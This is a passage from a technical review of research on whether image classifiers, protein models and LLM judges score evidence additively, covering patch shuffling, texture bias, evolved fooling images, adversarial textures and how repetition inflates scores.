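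Another test checked whether the effects of separate image parts add up. In an additive model, if hiding one part of an image lowers a logit by 2 and hiding another lowers it by 3, hiding both should lower it by 5. Brendel and Bethge divided images into square patches and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, first one patch at a time and then all together. Together, the replaced patches always covered about a quarter of the image and were one patch-width apart. They then correlated the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

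The masking test provides limited evidence about assembled images because it relies on a correlation, which ignores scale. If the joint effect were always 60 per cent of the sum of the separate effects, the correlation would be perfect, yet each extra piece of evidence would add less than its full amount. The test also removed content from real photographs, and adding a fifth wheel to a picture may not have the opposite effect of removing one.

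The deeper networks still relied heavily on small patches. Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 eight-by-eight-pixel patches that the 17-pixel BagNet rated most important, which covered about 13 per cent of the image. The average probability of the leading class was then 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. BagNet's ratings identified the important patches better than four standard methods that had access to the tested network's internals. BagNet would therefore be a fairly good guide for a search that picks patches for a different classifier.

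### Seams and overlapping windows

Even BagNet is not exactly additive over pieces pasted together, because some of its overlapping windows cross the seams between them. In a 224-pixel image made of four 112-pixel crops, 31 per cent of all possible 33-pixel windows cross a seam. With sixteen 56-pixel crops, 75 per cent do, and if the pieces are themselves only 33 pixels wide, nearly every window contains parts of at least two. The pieces' separate logits are little help in predicting how such windows will score. A seam may contain no evidence, or it may happen to form a pattern that scores higher than anything in the pieces, which a search will tend to keep.

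The receptive fields in the last layers of a standard ResNet-50 are wider than the 224-pixel image, so seams can affect every part of its final output.

A vision transformer divides an image into fixed patches, so it matters whether cuts fall on the patch boundaries. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) cut images into grids of various sizes, shuffled the pieces and tested DeiT, a family of transformers trained on ImageNet. Accuracy peaked when the shuffling grid matched the model's grid of 14 by 14 patches, because the shuffle then moved whole patches without changing their contents. A two-by-two grid of 112-pixel crops also lines up with 16-pixel patches, because 112 is a multiple of 16. A three-by-three grid of the same image doesn't line up, so some patches contain a seam.

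### Attention makes a patch's contribution depend on its surroundings

Aligned cuts do not make a transformer additive, because attention lets the same patch produce different features in different company.

*Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (2026) gives some idea of how much context matters. It uses DINO encoders, which are transformers trained without labels, to find the edited part of a picture by disturbing the picture slightly and recording how far each patch's features move. With one type of disturbance, the method scored 0.903 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when it disturbed and encoded the full image, 0.857 when it disturbed only local regions within the full image, and 0.735 when it encoded each region as a separate crop. On a second set of images, separate crops scored 0.453, slightly worse than chance. Sun and colleagues also score crops separately, so each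 crop is scored in a different context from the one in which it is used.

A token may not mainly represent the patch beneath it. *RADIO1D* (2026) tested how well single tokens from two current encoders could classify a whole image. In SigLIP2, an image-text encoder, three tokens did far better than the rest. They were in the same positions in every image and apparently summarized the whole picture. Treating SigLIP2's output at one of those positions as evidence from the patch there would be badly misleading. DINOv3's features followed the objects in the image more closely than SigLIP2's did.

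Position matters too. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* by editing a transformer's internal features without changing any pixels. They identified about 20 features that encode a patch's row or column. Moving these features to the same patch of a different image lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Moving them between patches of the same image, which scrambled the positions, lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 points more in the three classifiers they tested. In one case the label changed from coffee pot to water jug.

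Those three models add position to the tokens once, at the start. Many newer encoders, including DINOv3, use rotary encoding, which supplies the offsets between patches at every layer. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in their one classifier that used both methods, its accuracy fell from 80.5 to 37.4 per cent. They could not run the same test on DINOv3 because it has no classification layer. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that transformers became much less robust when trained without a consistent link between position codes and places in the image. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) attributes sensitivity to overall arrangement to attention between distant patches.

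### What happens when the patches are shuffled

Transformers looked much like BagNet in early experiments. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* that transformers could often classify shuffled images that people could not recognise, sometimes with high confidence. A transformer they trained only on shuffled images still classified 79.1 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, 5 points below the same model with normal training. Its accuracy on drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the classes fell by 17 points, so the unordered features were less useful outside photographs. Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT tolerated shuffling better than convolutional networks did, and concluded that position information was not crucial for correct classification.

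That conclusion doesn't hold for every transformer. *SiamJEPA* (2026) reports shuffling tests on two versions of an encoder trained without labels, with a simple classifier on top. Shuffling all 196 patches reduced accuracy from 71.3 to 21.3 per cent in one version and from 65.3 to 21.4 per cent in the other. The more accurate version reached 52.0 per cent when it received only a tenth of the patches, each in its proper place. Its higher accuracy with these few patches than with all of them shuffled is hard to explain if the model simply adds up evidence from separate patches.

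The size of the pieces makes a large difference. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues cut photographs into 9 or 36 pieces, shuffled them, and asked people and models to choose among 16 everyday categories. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that people and models each kept.

| | 9 pieces | 36 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% |
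| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a newer convolutional network) | 95% | 65% |
| ViT (the standard vision transformer) | 93% | 64% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% |

All the models did well with nine pieces. With 36, the gap between the two ResNets, which share an architecture, was larger than the gap between the modern ResNet and any transformer. Training therefore seems to matter at least as much as architecture. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) supports this with a ConvNeXt trained on images that contained patches from other images. As the pieces became smaller, this model's advantage over the ordinary ConvNeXt grew to more than 20 per cent, which brought it level with Swin, a transformer.

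The percentages in the table are probably higher than they would be for a random set of photographs, because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose images that a ResNet-50 classified very confidently, and because 16 broad categories are easier to tell apart than 1,000 narrow ones. They also note that shuffling creates block-like edges, which may affect a model separately from the loss of shape.

A shuffling test also can't by itself show that a model adds up its patches, because a model that used only its single best patch would ignore order just as completely as one that took the average. For patch logits of 6, 5, 2 and −1, the average is 3 and the maximum is 6, however the patches are arranged. Filling the grid with copies of the first patch doubles the average to 6 but leaves the maximum unchanged. The masking test can tell the two models apart too, because hiding the second-best patch lowers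 the average but not the maximum.

A score can also fall while accuracy stays the same, and a proxy estimate depends on the score. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) measured logits on 600 pairs of pictures that showed a shape within the glass of a mirror, either correctly arranged or scrambled. The correct arrangement had the higher logit for the intended class in all 21 comparisons across models and types of scrambling. Scrambling also changed local contrast and edges somewhat, but the result held for the third of the pictures where those changes were smallest. Arrangement therefore contributes to the score as well as to the label, at least for pictures whose class depends on an outline.

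All these tests rearranged a single picture. Their results may not carry over to a grid made from four photographs, which also mixes lighting, scale and background, and whose crops may show the same part of an object four times.

### Image-text models

CLIP kept nearly all its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled nine pieces of an image, but it lost much more on a harder task. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues had CLIP pick the right caption for each of 5,000 photographs from the captions for all of them. It chose correctly for 50.3 per cent of intact photographs and 28.4 per cent of photographs cut into nine shuffled pieces. BLIP, another image-text model, fell from 81.4 to 59.4 per cent. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the losses in their shuffling experiments as marginal for most models, but a drop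 of 22 points seems larger than that. Even so, 28 per cent is more than a thousand times better than guessing. The two studies probably differ because a dog is easy to recognise from scattered pieces, while telling one street scene from hundreds of others requires more of the layout.

CLIP is also poor at checking whether the parts of a picture are related as a caption describes. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested it on choosing between a caption such as "the horse is eating the grass" and the same caption with the nouns swapped, it was right 59 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For "to the left of" it scored 49 per cent. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that this weakness arises in the comparison between image and text, and that neither encoder shows it alone. A collage's score comes from that comparison, so a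 collage of an orange triangle and a blue square may score about as well for "an orange square and a blue triangle" as a correct picture would.

Vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's tokens to a language model, can seem even less sensitive to order. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) shuffled LLaVA-1.5's image tokens before they reached the language model, and accuracy on four sets of questions fell by only 0.2 to 2.7 points. But the encoder had already processed the intact picture, so each token could contain information about its position and neighbours. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found such information in the encoder output of newer models. Swapping only the tokens that covered an object did not change the models' answers about order, but swapping a whole strip of tokens did. Cutting up the picture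 is a harsher test than shuffling the tokens because the encoder never receives the original arrangement.

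## What repeating the same content does to a score

A classifier that averages patch logits gives its highest logit to a frame filled with copies of one patch. Researchers saw something similar in 2014, when a program searching for high-scoring images kept producing repeated patterns.

### Evolved pictures with repeated patterns

Nguyen and colleagues used AlexNet to score pictures on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their program mutates pictures and stores the best scorer for each class. It compares each mutated picture's score with the stored picture's score in every class, so a picture bred for one class can replace the stored picture for another.

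The program represented pictures in two ways. The direct encoding lists three colour values for every pixel, which the program set to random noise at the start and then changed separately. The indirect encoding is a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates using simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A sine wave applied to one coordinate makes a pattern repeat across the picture, and a bell curve makes it symmetrical, so this encoding produces repetition very easily.

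The median confidence across the classes was 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations with the indirect encoding, but only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations with the direct encoding. AlexNet's median confidence on photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7 per cent, so the indirect encoding's patterned pictures scored about as well as real ones. Someone who knew the label could often find a relevant feature in the picture, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. The same encoding had produced recognisable pictures on a website where people chose which pictures to breed, so these pictures were probably unrecognisable because the program selected them by AlexNet's score.

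Many of the pictures repeated one element many times. This might have been a by-product of the encoding, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the network on the edited pictures. The network's confidence fell for many of them, but only slightly. They concluded that the extra copies raised the score, and that the network had learned parts and local features more than the overall structure of objects.

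They gave no average for the size of the drop. A small drop in confidence can correspond to a large drop in the logit. If a picture has a probability of 0.9999 for its class and the other 999 classes have logits of 0, the winning logit is about 16.1. If an averaging classifier then loses a quarter of the copies and the gaps contribute nothing, the logit falls to 12.1, but the probability falls only to 0.994.

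Part of each score was specific to the network used in the search. Nguyen and colleagues tested the pictures on a second network with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The second network gave 64 per cent of them the same label. Among those, 97 per cent scored higher on the network that had guided the search, as one would expect if the search had selected for that network's errors. Only about a fifth of the labels matched between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures. Searching against the average score of three networks was harder, but the program still found pictures with at least 90 per cent confidence for 231 classes.

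### Retraining on the pictures that fooled the network

An obvious remedy is to add the evolved pictures to the training data as a separate class. Nguyen and colleagues tried this first on LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They added 6,000 evolved pictures as an eleventh class, trained a new network, evolved pictures against it, added 1,000 of those, and continued until they had fifteen networks. By then the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence for newly evolved pictures fell to 73 per cent with the fourth network, but was 98 per cent with the fifth and 99 per cent with the fifteenth.

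Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. After one round with 9,000 evolved pictures, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not fall. Retraining did not prevent the attack when the evolved pictures were not overrepresented in this way.

The retrained network seems to have learned the style of the drawing program. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same encoding, it put 45 of them in the new class. An evaluator retrained on bad collages might similarly learn to reject all collages, including good ones.

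### The same attack on newer classifiers

In *SPOOF* (December 2025), Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated both searches on AlexNet and extended them to ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They also added a simpler method, SPOOF, which starts with a black image, sets one colour channel of one random pixel to a random value, and keeps the change if the target class's probability rises. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 classes, in per cent.

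| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned pictures | 2,000 | 90.8 | 51.6 | 79.5 |
| Patterned pictures | 50,000 | 99.2 | 81.8 | 92.4 |
| Separate pixels | 8,000 | 25.9 | 28.7 | 95.1 |
| Separate pixels | 50,000 | 99.9 | 79.5 | 99.5 |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |

The first and third rows closely match the original AlexNet results. But with 50,000 queries per class, patterned pictures lose their large advantage on AlexNet. Patterns apparently helped the original search reach a high score quickly, but a longer search reached one without them.

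Gupta and colleagues found ViT-B/16 the easiest of the three models to fool. This holds for separate pixels and for SPOOF, which reached a median of 95 per cent in only 13,700 queries, but patterned pictures scored higher on AlexNet at both budgets. SPOOF's final images differed from plain black in fewer than 4 per cent of their pixels.

The study does not test the effect of repetition, because it never adds or removes copies of an element while keeping the rest of the picture the same. But it shows that a picture can get a very high score without any repeated pattern, so a high score alone is not evidence that repetition caused it.

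Retraining helped less here than in 2014. Patterned pictures still reached a median of 84 per cent on the retrained AlexNet, and SPOOF exceeded 97 per cent on all three retrained networks with 150,000 queries. Retraining clearly succeeded only for ResNet-50 against separate pixels, where the median fell from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent. Gupta and colleagues changed only the final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had retrained the whole network, which may explain much of the difference for patterned pictures.

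### Why copies of a good patch can make a poor texture

Work on clothing that hides people from detectors shows that copying a strong patch does not always preserve its effect. The evaluator here is a program that finds people in photographs, and a successful pattern lowers its confidence that a person is there. A printed patch can do this when it faces the camera, but a camera at another angle captures only part of it. Covering the clothes with copies may not solve this, because the camera may capture the edges of several copies and no complete one.

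Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, measured the strength of each attack by the detector's average precision, which was 1.000 on unaltered photographs. A lower figure means a stronger attack. An existing patch, used whole, reduced it to 0.352. Random crops from a tiled sheet of the same patch reduced it only to 0.827, not much better than the 0.963 for random colours.

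Their solution was to optimise a unit for tiling from the start. They treated its left and right edges as joined, and its top and bottom edges as joined, which makes it a torus, the surface of a ring. A crop that runs off one side continues on the opposite side, as it would on a tiled sheet. The optimisation takes crops at random positions and improves the unit for all of them, including those that cross a join. Applying this directly to pixels reduced average precision to 0.664. The strongest version instead joined the edges of an image-generating network's input, and random crops of its output reduced average precision to 0.362, almost as low as the original patch used whole.

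The same problem can affect a grid of copies if a later step crops or resizes it, because the evaluator then receives fragments that nobody scored. In tests with real clothes, the texture hid people in 89 per cent of cases on a dress, 77 per cent on a T-shirt and 29 per cent on a skirt, averaged over several detection thresholds. Hu and colleagues attribute the differences to the area of texture in view. A larger visible area also contains more copies, so these tests cannot separate the two effects.

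### How to isolate the effect of copies

An experiment on repetition has to change the number of copies and nothing else. A researcher could take one patch of a beagle's ear, keep it at a fixed size, and place it in 1, 2, 4, 8 or all 16 positions of a four-by-four grid. Neutral content fills the remaining positions. If $a$ is the patch's logit, $b$ the filler's and $k$ the number of copies, a classifier that averages its patches gives

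$$z(k) = \frac{k\,a + (16-k)\,b}{16}$$

which is a straight line in $k$. A classifier that uses only its best patch jumps to $a$ with the first copy and stays there. Taking $a = 6$ and $b = 0$, with logits of 0 for the other 999 classes, gives the following results.

| Copies | Logit if the classifier averages | Probability if it averages | Logit if it uses its best patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 6 |
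| 4 | 1.5 | 0.004 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.02 | 6 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.29 | 6 |

Each copy adds the same amount to the logit, but the probability column could make the last eight copies seem to matter far more than the first eight. The experiment should therefore record logits.

The filler is the hardest part to get right, since even plain black squares made a ResNet-50 predict crossword puzzles. Using several fillers, and scoring a grid of each filler alone, would show how much the result depends on the filler. The positions of the copies should vary at random, and on a transformer the pieces should line up with the model's patches. A second series should replace the copies with different beagle patches that have similar individual scores. If the two series give the same curve, the classifier is responding to the amount of evidence rather than to repetition.

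The patch also needs to come from outside any search that used the same classifier. Nguyen and colleagues removed copies from pictures that a search had already selected through thousands of comparisons of AlexNet scores. Almost any change to such a picture is likely to lower its score, even if it doesn't remove a copy.

### Protein models that copy from the other repeat

*In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (Kantroo, Wagner and Machta, 2025) describes a similar experiment on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Biologists use the probability the model gives a whole sequence as a proxy estimate of whether the protein would work. The experiment measured this with pseudo-perplexity, which is calculated from the average log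 probability the model gives the correct amino acids when each is hidden in turn. Its lowest possible value is 1, for a model that predicts every amino acid correctly and with certainty.

The effect first appeared in a set of 76,361 natural protein segments, where a large proportion of the best-scoring ones contained repeats. When each of 1,000 segments was then joined to a copy of itself, its pseudo-perplexity under ESM2, a widely used transformer, fell to about 1. The same happened with duplicated random strings of amino acids, which have no biological meaning.

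When a sequence is doubled, ESM2's score improves because the model finds the hidden amino acid in the other copy. Averaging does not explain the improvement, since a model that scored every amino acid separately would give the doubled sequence the same average as a single one. ESM2's uncertainty returned when Kantroo and colleagues also hid the matching position in the other copy, but not when they hid a different position. When they replaced the matching amino acid with one that did not fit, the model usually predicted the replacement. Copying still improved the score when the two copies differed at half their positions.

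The effect of extra copies depended on the architecture. Predictions from CARP, a convolutional model, became certain after one doubling if the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids. With units of 100 amino acids, its uncertainty fell only gradually as the number of copies rose from one to four. Predictions from LC-PLM, which does not rely mainly on standard attention or convolutions, never became fully certain, even with 32 copies of a very short unit.

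In part of the study, Kantroo and colleagues controlled for length by comparing two to five copies of a protein with equally long sequences that contained one copy followed by random amino acids. They measured how much useful information ESM2's internal features held about the first copy. Repeats reduced this information more than random filler did, and more copies reduced it further, so extra length alone doesn't explain the loss. However, this comparison tested the features rather than the likelihood score, and each added copy made the sequence longer, unlike in a grid of fixed size.

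*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) traced the copying in two newer models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, to attention heads in the middle layers. These heads link a hidden amino acid to its counterpart in the other copy and pass on the counterpart's identity. Both models filled in the hidden amino acid correctly at least 99 per cent of the time when the copies were identical, and about 79 per cent of the time when the copies differed near the hidden position.

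### Confident structures for meaningless repeats

Programs that predict a protein's shape can also give repeats high scores. In *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) made 78 random units of 5 to 30 amino acids and repeated each ten times. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted that 32 of the resulting sequences would form β-solenoids, which are long coils of flat strands. Its average confidence in these was 76.7 out of 100, and 16 scored above 80. Several had like charges stacked inside the coil, where they would repel one another. Two such predicted structures became unstable in simulations, while a natural β-solenoid did not.

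AlphaFold 3 predicted even more β-solenoids (44), but their average confidence was 60.9 and only two scored above 80. Two other predictors produced fewer and were also less confident. A newer or different evaluator may therefore make the same doubtful prediction but give a better warning by assigning it lower confidence. Pratt and colleagues suggest one could regard the repeats as adversarial inputs, although they built the sequences at random rather than searching for high scores. They always used ten copies, so their results do not show how confidence changes with the number of copies. Nobody made the proteins to check their real shapes.

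*TheBioCollection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in sequences written by a language model. Before extra training, the output was very repetitive but had high structural confidence. The paper attributes this to structure predictors matching short patterns they have memorised. This explanation is plausible, but the work did not test it with a controlled experiment.

Repetition can also lower structural confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* that repetition made generated proteins less reliable by AlphaFold's own measures. Much of that repetition was a long run of one amino acid or a very short motif, whereas Pratt and colleagues mostly repeated longer, varied units. The effect probably depends a good deal on the content of the repeated unit, so repetition does not always inflate the score.

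### Language-model judges and padded answers

People also use language models to judge which of two answers is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested three such judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new version in front of the old one, so a list of five points became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

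All three judges correctly declared a tie between identical answers. But the added list was a paraphrase, so the test does not show how they would have treated an exact copy. The list also made the answer longer and perhaps made it look more thorough, and either could have swayed the judges. Zheng and colleagues described the result as a bias towards long answers. Explaining it does not require the averaging in image classifiers or the copying in protein models.

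Later judges differ in how they respond to added filler. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured the padded answers by 0.24 to 0.44 on the study's scale, while GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04) and Claude slightly favoured the shorter answers (−0.12). When the longer answer was more complete, every judge usually chose it. Applying the same length correction to every judge would therefore make some of them worse.

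The judge's instructions also affect how much repetition changes a score. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) added redundant text to one of two answers and tested five open-weight judges. With an ordinary prompt, the padding shifted about 4 to 11 per cent of the outcome towards the padded answer, but the most robust prompting method cut this to 2 per cent or less. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) found that wordiness had little effect on scores when judges received a detailed rubric.

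The broadest recent survey, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), found almost no preference for length. It tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, and the correlation between verdicts and differences in length was below 0.011 for all of them. But it used ordinary pairs of answers, without inserted repetition. Longer answers in such pairs can be more complete as well as more padded, so a judge could reward padding in some cases and penalise it in others, yet still show a correlation near zero.

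These results may not carry over to reward models, which usually output a score without following a written rubric. A direct test would give a reward model the same answer with one, two and four versions of its list, alongside answers of equal length padded with unrelated text.

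## What texture bias tells us about an evaluator

A common explanation for high scores on shuffled or repeated patches is texture bias, a tendency to classify by surface pattern where people would classify by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) made the idea well known with a picture of a cat with elephant skin. People called it a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant. Later researchers have disputed how the experiment measured the bias and whether "texture" is the right word for what the networks use.

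### One object's shape with another's texture

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, all from 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and clock. The texture images for animals were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so their texture images showed many of the same object together, such as rows of bottles. The researchers kept only images that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

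They combined the images in pairs by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a picture until it matches one source in content and another in style, as measured by a convolutional network. To match the content, the picture must produce similar activations at each position. To match the style, it must have similar Gram matrices. If $F_{im}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $m$ in some layer, the Gram matrix of that layer has the entries

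$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im} F_{jm}$$

An entry is large when features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active in the same places. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where. It therefore measures patch statistics, meaning how often each kind of local pattern occurs in an image.

The results are known as cue-conflict images. They are themselves chimeric inputs, although style transfer blends its two sources and a collage puts them side by side. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues converted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories. They then calculated

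$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that matched the shape and $n_{\text{texture}}$ the number that matched the texture. Answers that matched neither do not count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The figure was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16, the network whose logits came closest to BagNet's. Another ten people, who were told to ignore the shape and choose the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

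The architecture does not force a network to prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its texture no longer indicated its class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. Small patches were of little use for classifying the repainted pictures. A BagNet with nine-pixel patches had the right label among its top five for only 10 per cent of them, compared with 70 per cent of ordinary pictures.

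### What else the texture carried

Burgert and colleagues argue that the experiment did not isolate texture, because style transfer also copied colours and pieces of outline from the texture image. In one of their examples, the texture applied to a boat came from chairs. A network that labels the image "chair" may be responding to recognisable parts of chairs. Such parts are hard to avoid when the texture image contains many whole objects.

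The texture also filled the background, but the shape appeared only on the object. This strongly affects the output of a network that averages evidence over positions. Suppose patches on the cat's outline cover a quarter of the picture and each has a logit of 6 for "cat", while the elephant skin gives a logit of 2 for "elephant" everywhere. The averages are 1.5 for "cat" and 2 for "elephant", so the network classifies the picture as an elephant, even though the logit for a patch of outline is three times the logit for a patch of skin.

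There is good evidence that the background contributes to the measured bias. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tested 86 networks on versions of the images with the background texture removed, and their shape bias rose substantially, about as much as it does from training on stylised pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had also found weaker texture bias in a control that used texture-filled silhouettes on a white background.

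Burgert and colleagues' remaining objection is that the response screen showed human participants silhouette icons, which may have nudged those who were unsure towards the shape. They used written category names in their own experiment but did not repeat the cue-conflict test with those names, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The pictures were also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures. Their agreement with one another was 0.73 on the shapes and 0.29 on the textures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When convolutional networks could choose from their full set of labels, they named the shape in 4 per cent of cases and the texture in 21 per cent, so most of their answers matched neither. Shape bias leaves those answers out, so a network that names the shape in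 8 per cent of cases and the texture in 2 per cent has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80 and 20 per cent.

Kim and colleagues made a replacement test with separate pictures for shape and texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the right label. A ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 is neutral, and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The 0.49 depends partly on which classes the researchers chose, because the shape pictures show things like clocks and hourglasses while the texture pictures show things like strawberries and brain coral. Still, the gap between the two scores shows how much the measured preference depends on the test images.

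In effect, a shape bias from cue-conflict images is a proxy estimate when someone uses it to describe how a network classifies ordinary photographs.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert and colleagues took ordinary photographs and removed one kind of information from each. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. The same experiment, which used 800 photographs and twenty people, included their tests with shuffled pieces. Shuffling nine pieces disrupted global shape, and shuffling 36 disrupted local shape. The table shows both sets of results, again as shares of original accuracy.

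| | Less texture | Less global shape | Less local shape | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76% | 80% | 22% | 86% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and mainly use local shape. The large loss from shuffling 36 pieces supports the claim about local shape, but the comparison with texture isn't quite even. By their measurements, a filter almost identical to the one in the experiment left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the difference between 80 and 28 per cent may therefore reflect the stronger intervention on shape. However, a blur that removed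 more texture gave similar results in their tests on several sets of photographs.

The 16-category test also understates how much texture matters for finer distinctions. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62 per cent of its accuracy with less texture and 24 per cent with less local shape. Local shape mattered more in 88 per cent of the classes. Zebras, spider's webs and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

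Part of the accuracy lost to shuffling comes from the seams between pieces. Burgert and colleagues copied only these lines onto intact photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid of lines, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 7 per cent when the pieces were also shuffled. ConvNeXt V2 kept 91 per cent with the lines and 35 per cent with shuffling. The same seams can therefore greatly reduce one evaluator's accuracy and only slightly reduce another's, even when all the content is in place.

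Modern training does not always help as much as it helped the ResNet-50. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had elaborate training, but they did no better than the basic ResNet-50 on images cut into 36 shuffled pieces. So a network's age or length of training does not reliably predict how it will respond to an assembled image.

The disagreement over texture and local shape is partly about words. In a 224-pixel picture, the nine pieces are about 75 pixels wide and the 36 pieces about 37. The basic ResNet-50 did well with the larger pieces and badly with the smaller ones, so much of what it needs apparently fits in a 75-pixel window but not a 37-pixel one. A dog's muzzle might be an example, and Burgert and colleagues would call that local shape. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, and they allow it to contain small shapes, such as bottles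 repeated in rows.

The name makes little difference for the grid of beagle crops. Each crop is 112 pixels wide, so it has room for any feature that survives in a 75-pixel piece. A network that relies on such features can give the grid a high score even if the four crops don't fit together as a dog.

CLIP's accuracy matched people's almost exactly in this experiment, which recorded only the category chosen. Someone who recognises a dog in 36 shuffled pieces also sees that the picture is scrambled, and would say so if asked how good it was. We can't tell from CLIP's accuracy whether its score reflects the damage.

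### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

How much an evaluator relies on each kind of information also depends on what it was trained to recognise. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests with ResNet-50s trained on five datasets from each of three fields.

- On ordinary photographs, shuffling did the most harm, and reducing texture or removing colour did little.
- On medical images, removing colour caused a large drop in most datasets. One exception was a set of chest X-rays, which are grey to begin with. Reducing texture did moderate harm on images of tissue and blood cells.
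- On satellite and aerial images, reducing texture did substantial harm in every dataset, and removing colour also lowered accuracy. Shuffling mattered less than it did for photographs.

These differences make sense, because fields and residential areas are largely defined by repeated patterns. A picture assembled from four crops of farmland is still farmland in most respects, so a high score may be accurate. A score that ignores arrangement is a problem only when the target quantity depends on arrangement. In pathology, differences in staining between the tiles of a composite might affect the score more than the order of the tiles, although the experiments did not test this.

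Satellite models that started from an ImageNet model lost up to 20 per cent less performance from reduced texture or colour than models trained from scratch, but up to 7 per cent more from shuffling. Two evaluators built for the same task can therefore respond differently to the same collage.

### The same patches arranged as two objects

A more direct test of whether a model uses the whole picture is to keep every patch and change only the arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* does this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

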